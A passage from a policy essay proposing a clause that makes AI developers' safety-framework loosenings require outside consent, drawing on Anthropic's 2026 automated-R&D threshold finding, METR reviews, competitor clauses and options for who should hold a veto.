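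The exemption makes good sense for quantization, because rounding off a model's numbers rarely makes it more capable. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, because a model just below a threshold for biological weapons might cross it after extra training on virology papers. Under the direction test, the footnote loosens the scope, but the consent holder could accept the part on quantization and refuse the rest. The rule that the old text stays with a model also needs to cover derived models. Otherwise a company could retrain a model slightly and claim that a new assessment had begun under the looser text.

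### Whether different people would agree

The clause works only if different people usually classify a change the same way. The best available evidence is Zhu's study, which measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three runs of one Claude model sorted 710 commitments into categories such as strengthened, weakened and removed, with an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91 across runs. On a sample of fifty items, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's final codes at 0.92.

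Agreement was lower on the hard cases. Zhu re-examined the 249 items on which any run had disagreed with the earlier codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded these items again without seeing the answers, and matched the re-examined codes for 83% of them. In all, rechecking changed 43 of the 710 codes for what had happened to a commitment.

These results suggest that written rules can make most classifications consistent. One of Zhu's rules counts a change that partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment as a weakening. It applied to 54 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, and without it, coders would have had to decide whether the strengthening or the weakening mattered more. But the coders were all Claude models applying Zhu's rules, and none had a stake in the result. A company that wants to avoid a 90-day wait will draft its proposals to be hard to classify, so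 someone outside the company should settle disputes.

### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that early signs pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

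Anthropic had put its revised definition into effect on July 8, a week before that date. With a 90-day wait, the earlier wording would have applied until October 6, and the August report would have had to use it. Anthropic publicly explained the revision, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and the timing does not show that it changed the definition to avoid a finding. But the timing illustrates why a definition should not change while a company is measuring its models against it.

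Anthropic disclosed the finding in documents for investors. On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published work that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10 Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

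A day earlier, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Counting expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete, but it also makes the finding hard to check, since Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much faster it expects progress to be.

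The threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic plans instead to log and analyze all critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security research, test its models' behavior systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. After the November finding, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on November 30 had a different reason. According to Johnson, Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

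Accounts differ on what the six-week delay covers. Johnson describes a later release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Nolan is right, the delay goes further than a pause in releases and is closer to the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not always punish caution, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

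The model clause would have changed little in November, because Anthropic did not amend its policy. It would have mattered in July.

### Pressure on the finding

A one-way amendment rule protects the text of a threshold but not the judgment of whether a model has crossed it. A company that cannot easily relax a safeguard can still avoid it by concluding that the model has not reached the threshold. The rule could therefore increase the pressure on staff that Karnofsky saw in the old pledge.

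The November finding is consistent with this view. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any released model had met it, and the declaration led to plans and reports, not to a compulsory halt. The company might have been slower to make the same finding under the old policy. But it had another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

A framework can reduce the pressure by requiring safeguards once the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It can also let an outside reviewer's doubts trigger them. METR published its doubts almost four months after July 15 and only five days before Anthropic's finding, so this would help only if reviewers worked much faster. A framework could also increase the consequences gradually, with more monitoring at the first signs of danger and a halt only at a higher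 level. The company would then have less reason to deny that it had reached each step.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards because of what a rival does. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's old policy had a limited exception for cases where competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

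The argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But a second unguarded model still adds some risk, especially if it is cheaper or more reliable. The clauses can also let one developer's careless release lower the standard for others. Suppose two developers each block 95% of misuse attempts, and one then releases a model that blocks only 80%. Such a clause could let the other drop to 80% too.

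Adding such a clause is a loosening under the direction test because it creates a new exception. Once the clause is in the framework, however, the company can lower a safeguard without an amendment. Paragraph 4 of the model clause therefore limits relaxations based on a competitor's conduct to 42 days a year. A company that wants more time must persuade the consent holder and wait.

Under Anthropic's current policy, competitors' actions are mostly a reason to do more. If a rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match or exceed it, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. The rule works in one direction, because a rival's failure does not lower Anthropic's standard.

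Two other commitments can require a delay, but both depend on strong evidence about competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can release the company without a vote. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must delay until its overall protection at least matches theirs. A company will seldom know enough about its rivals' unreleased models to be sure that either condition holds.

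### Who should hold the power to consent

A consent holder needs to be independent of the company, understand the evidence and have the legal power to refuse. Candidates for the role differ in which of these requirements they meet best.

| Candidate | Independence | Knowledge | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No financial stake, but part of Anthropic's own governance | Regular briefings and every risk report | Elects some directors but cannot veto a policy change |
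| Government regulator | Independent of the company, but exposed to politics | Depends on its staff and its right to see evidence | Strong, if a law provides it |
| Outside reviewer, such as METR | Strong, if it does not depend on AI companies for income | Potentially deep, on terms the company sets | Can criticize but not refuse |
| Contract partner, such as an insurer or a large customer | Has commercial interests of its own | Often limited | Can sue if the company breaks the contract |

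Anthropic could make the Trust a consent holder by requiring the board to get its approval for policy changes instead of only consulting it. The Trust already has approval power over the choice of outside reviewers. It is harder to predict whether the Trust would use a veto. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

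METR has shown that it will disagree in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. But as a reviewer, METR can only comment, not block a decision. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential material and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. If METR held a veto, it could use the redacted evidence to decide, but the public could not easily check the decision.

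Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers would also suit a consent holder. A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the work must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Johnson reports that Anthropic now also has evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture working inside the company with "employee-like access". Such access could give a consent holder the knowledge it needs, though people who work inside a company every day may come to share its assumptions.

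A regulator would have the strongest power to refuse a company's request to loosen its commitments. Amodei has suggested that a federal AI center could get legal authority to decide when a pause is warranted. But a new administration might want weaker rules, as the Department of Energy did with efficiency standards, and approve every loosening a company requested.

Until such a law exists, the best arrangement for Anthropic seems to be an enforceable contract that requires approval from both the Trust and an outside reviewer. Two independent outsiders can catch a mistake that all the directors share, but not if the Trust simply follows the reviewer.

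The contract should bar the company from dismissing a consent holder while a proposal is pending. It should also state the question the consent holder must answer, such as whether the change would significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, and require written reasons by a fixed date. These requirements would make it harder for a consent holder to refuse every change on principle, as some members of the whaling commission did. If the consent holder does not reply, the safeguard should stay.

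### When a better safeguard looks weaker

A strict direction test can block improvements. Suppose an old filter stops 95 of 100 test attacks and a new one stops 97, but the new one misses two attacks that the old one stopped. If the framework named the old filter, replacing it would count as loosening, and the company would have to keep using the worse filter for at least another 90 days.

The solution is to state most safeguards as results. If the framework required a filter that stops at least 95 of the 100 attacks, the company could switch filters without amending the framework. Anthropic does something similar when it promises protections against chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first filters of this kind. It can replace them with a different kind of system as long as the new one is no easier to defeat.

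However, results are harder for outsiders to verify than a list of controls. An inspector can see whether two people must approve access to the model weights, but not whether security is good enough to stop a criminal group. In 2024 Anthropic replaced many detailed requirements with general standards, partly so that it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved, but the change also gave it more room to decide for itself whether it had met the new standards. For safeguards that nobody can test well, the framework should keep the specific controls and let the company replace one only after running the old and new versions side by side for an outside reviewer.

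### A board that repeals its own rule

Although Paragraph 6 formally protects the clause, a board that adopts a policy by ordinary vote can usually repeal it the same way, whatever the policy says about its own repeal. The rule therefore needs support from something the board does not control.

The company could put the clause in its charter, because changing a charter usually also requires shareholders' approval. But shareholders in a listed company such as Anthropic may want weaker safeguards if they expect higher profits as a result. Putting the clause in the framework covered by California's SB 53 could also help. The law's fines are small for a leading AI developer, but a public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more.

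A contract can give an outsider the right to go to court, but the two parties can normally agree to change it. A customer that wants access to a more capable model might release the developer from its promise. The other party should therefore be an organization that gains nothing from loosening the promise, such as an independent trustee that holds the company's deposit.

Some directors may not want a binding rule. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, one of its board members wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and they untie him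 once the ship is out of danger. They can judge when to do so because wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song. A developer's consent holder would have a harder task. To decide when the danger had passed, it would have to rely on evidence that is often unclear and that the company largely controls.
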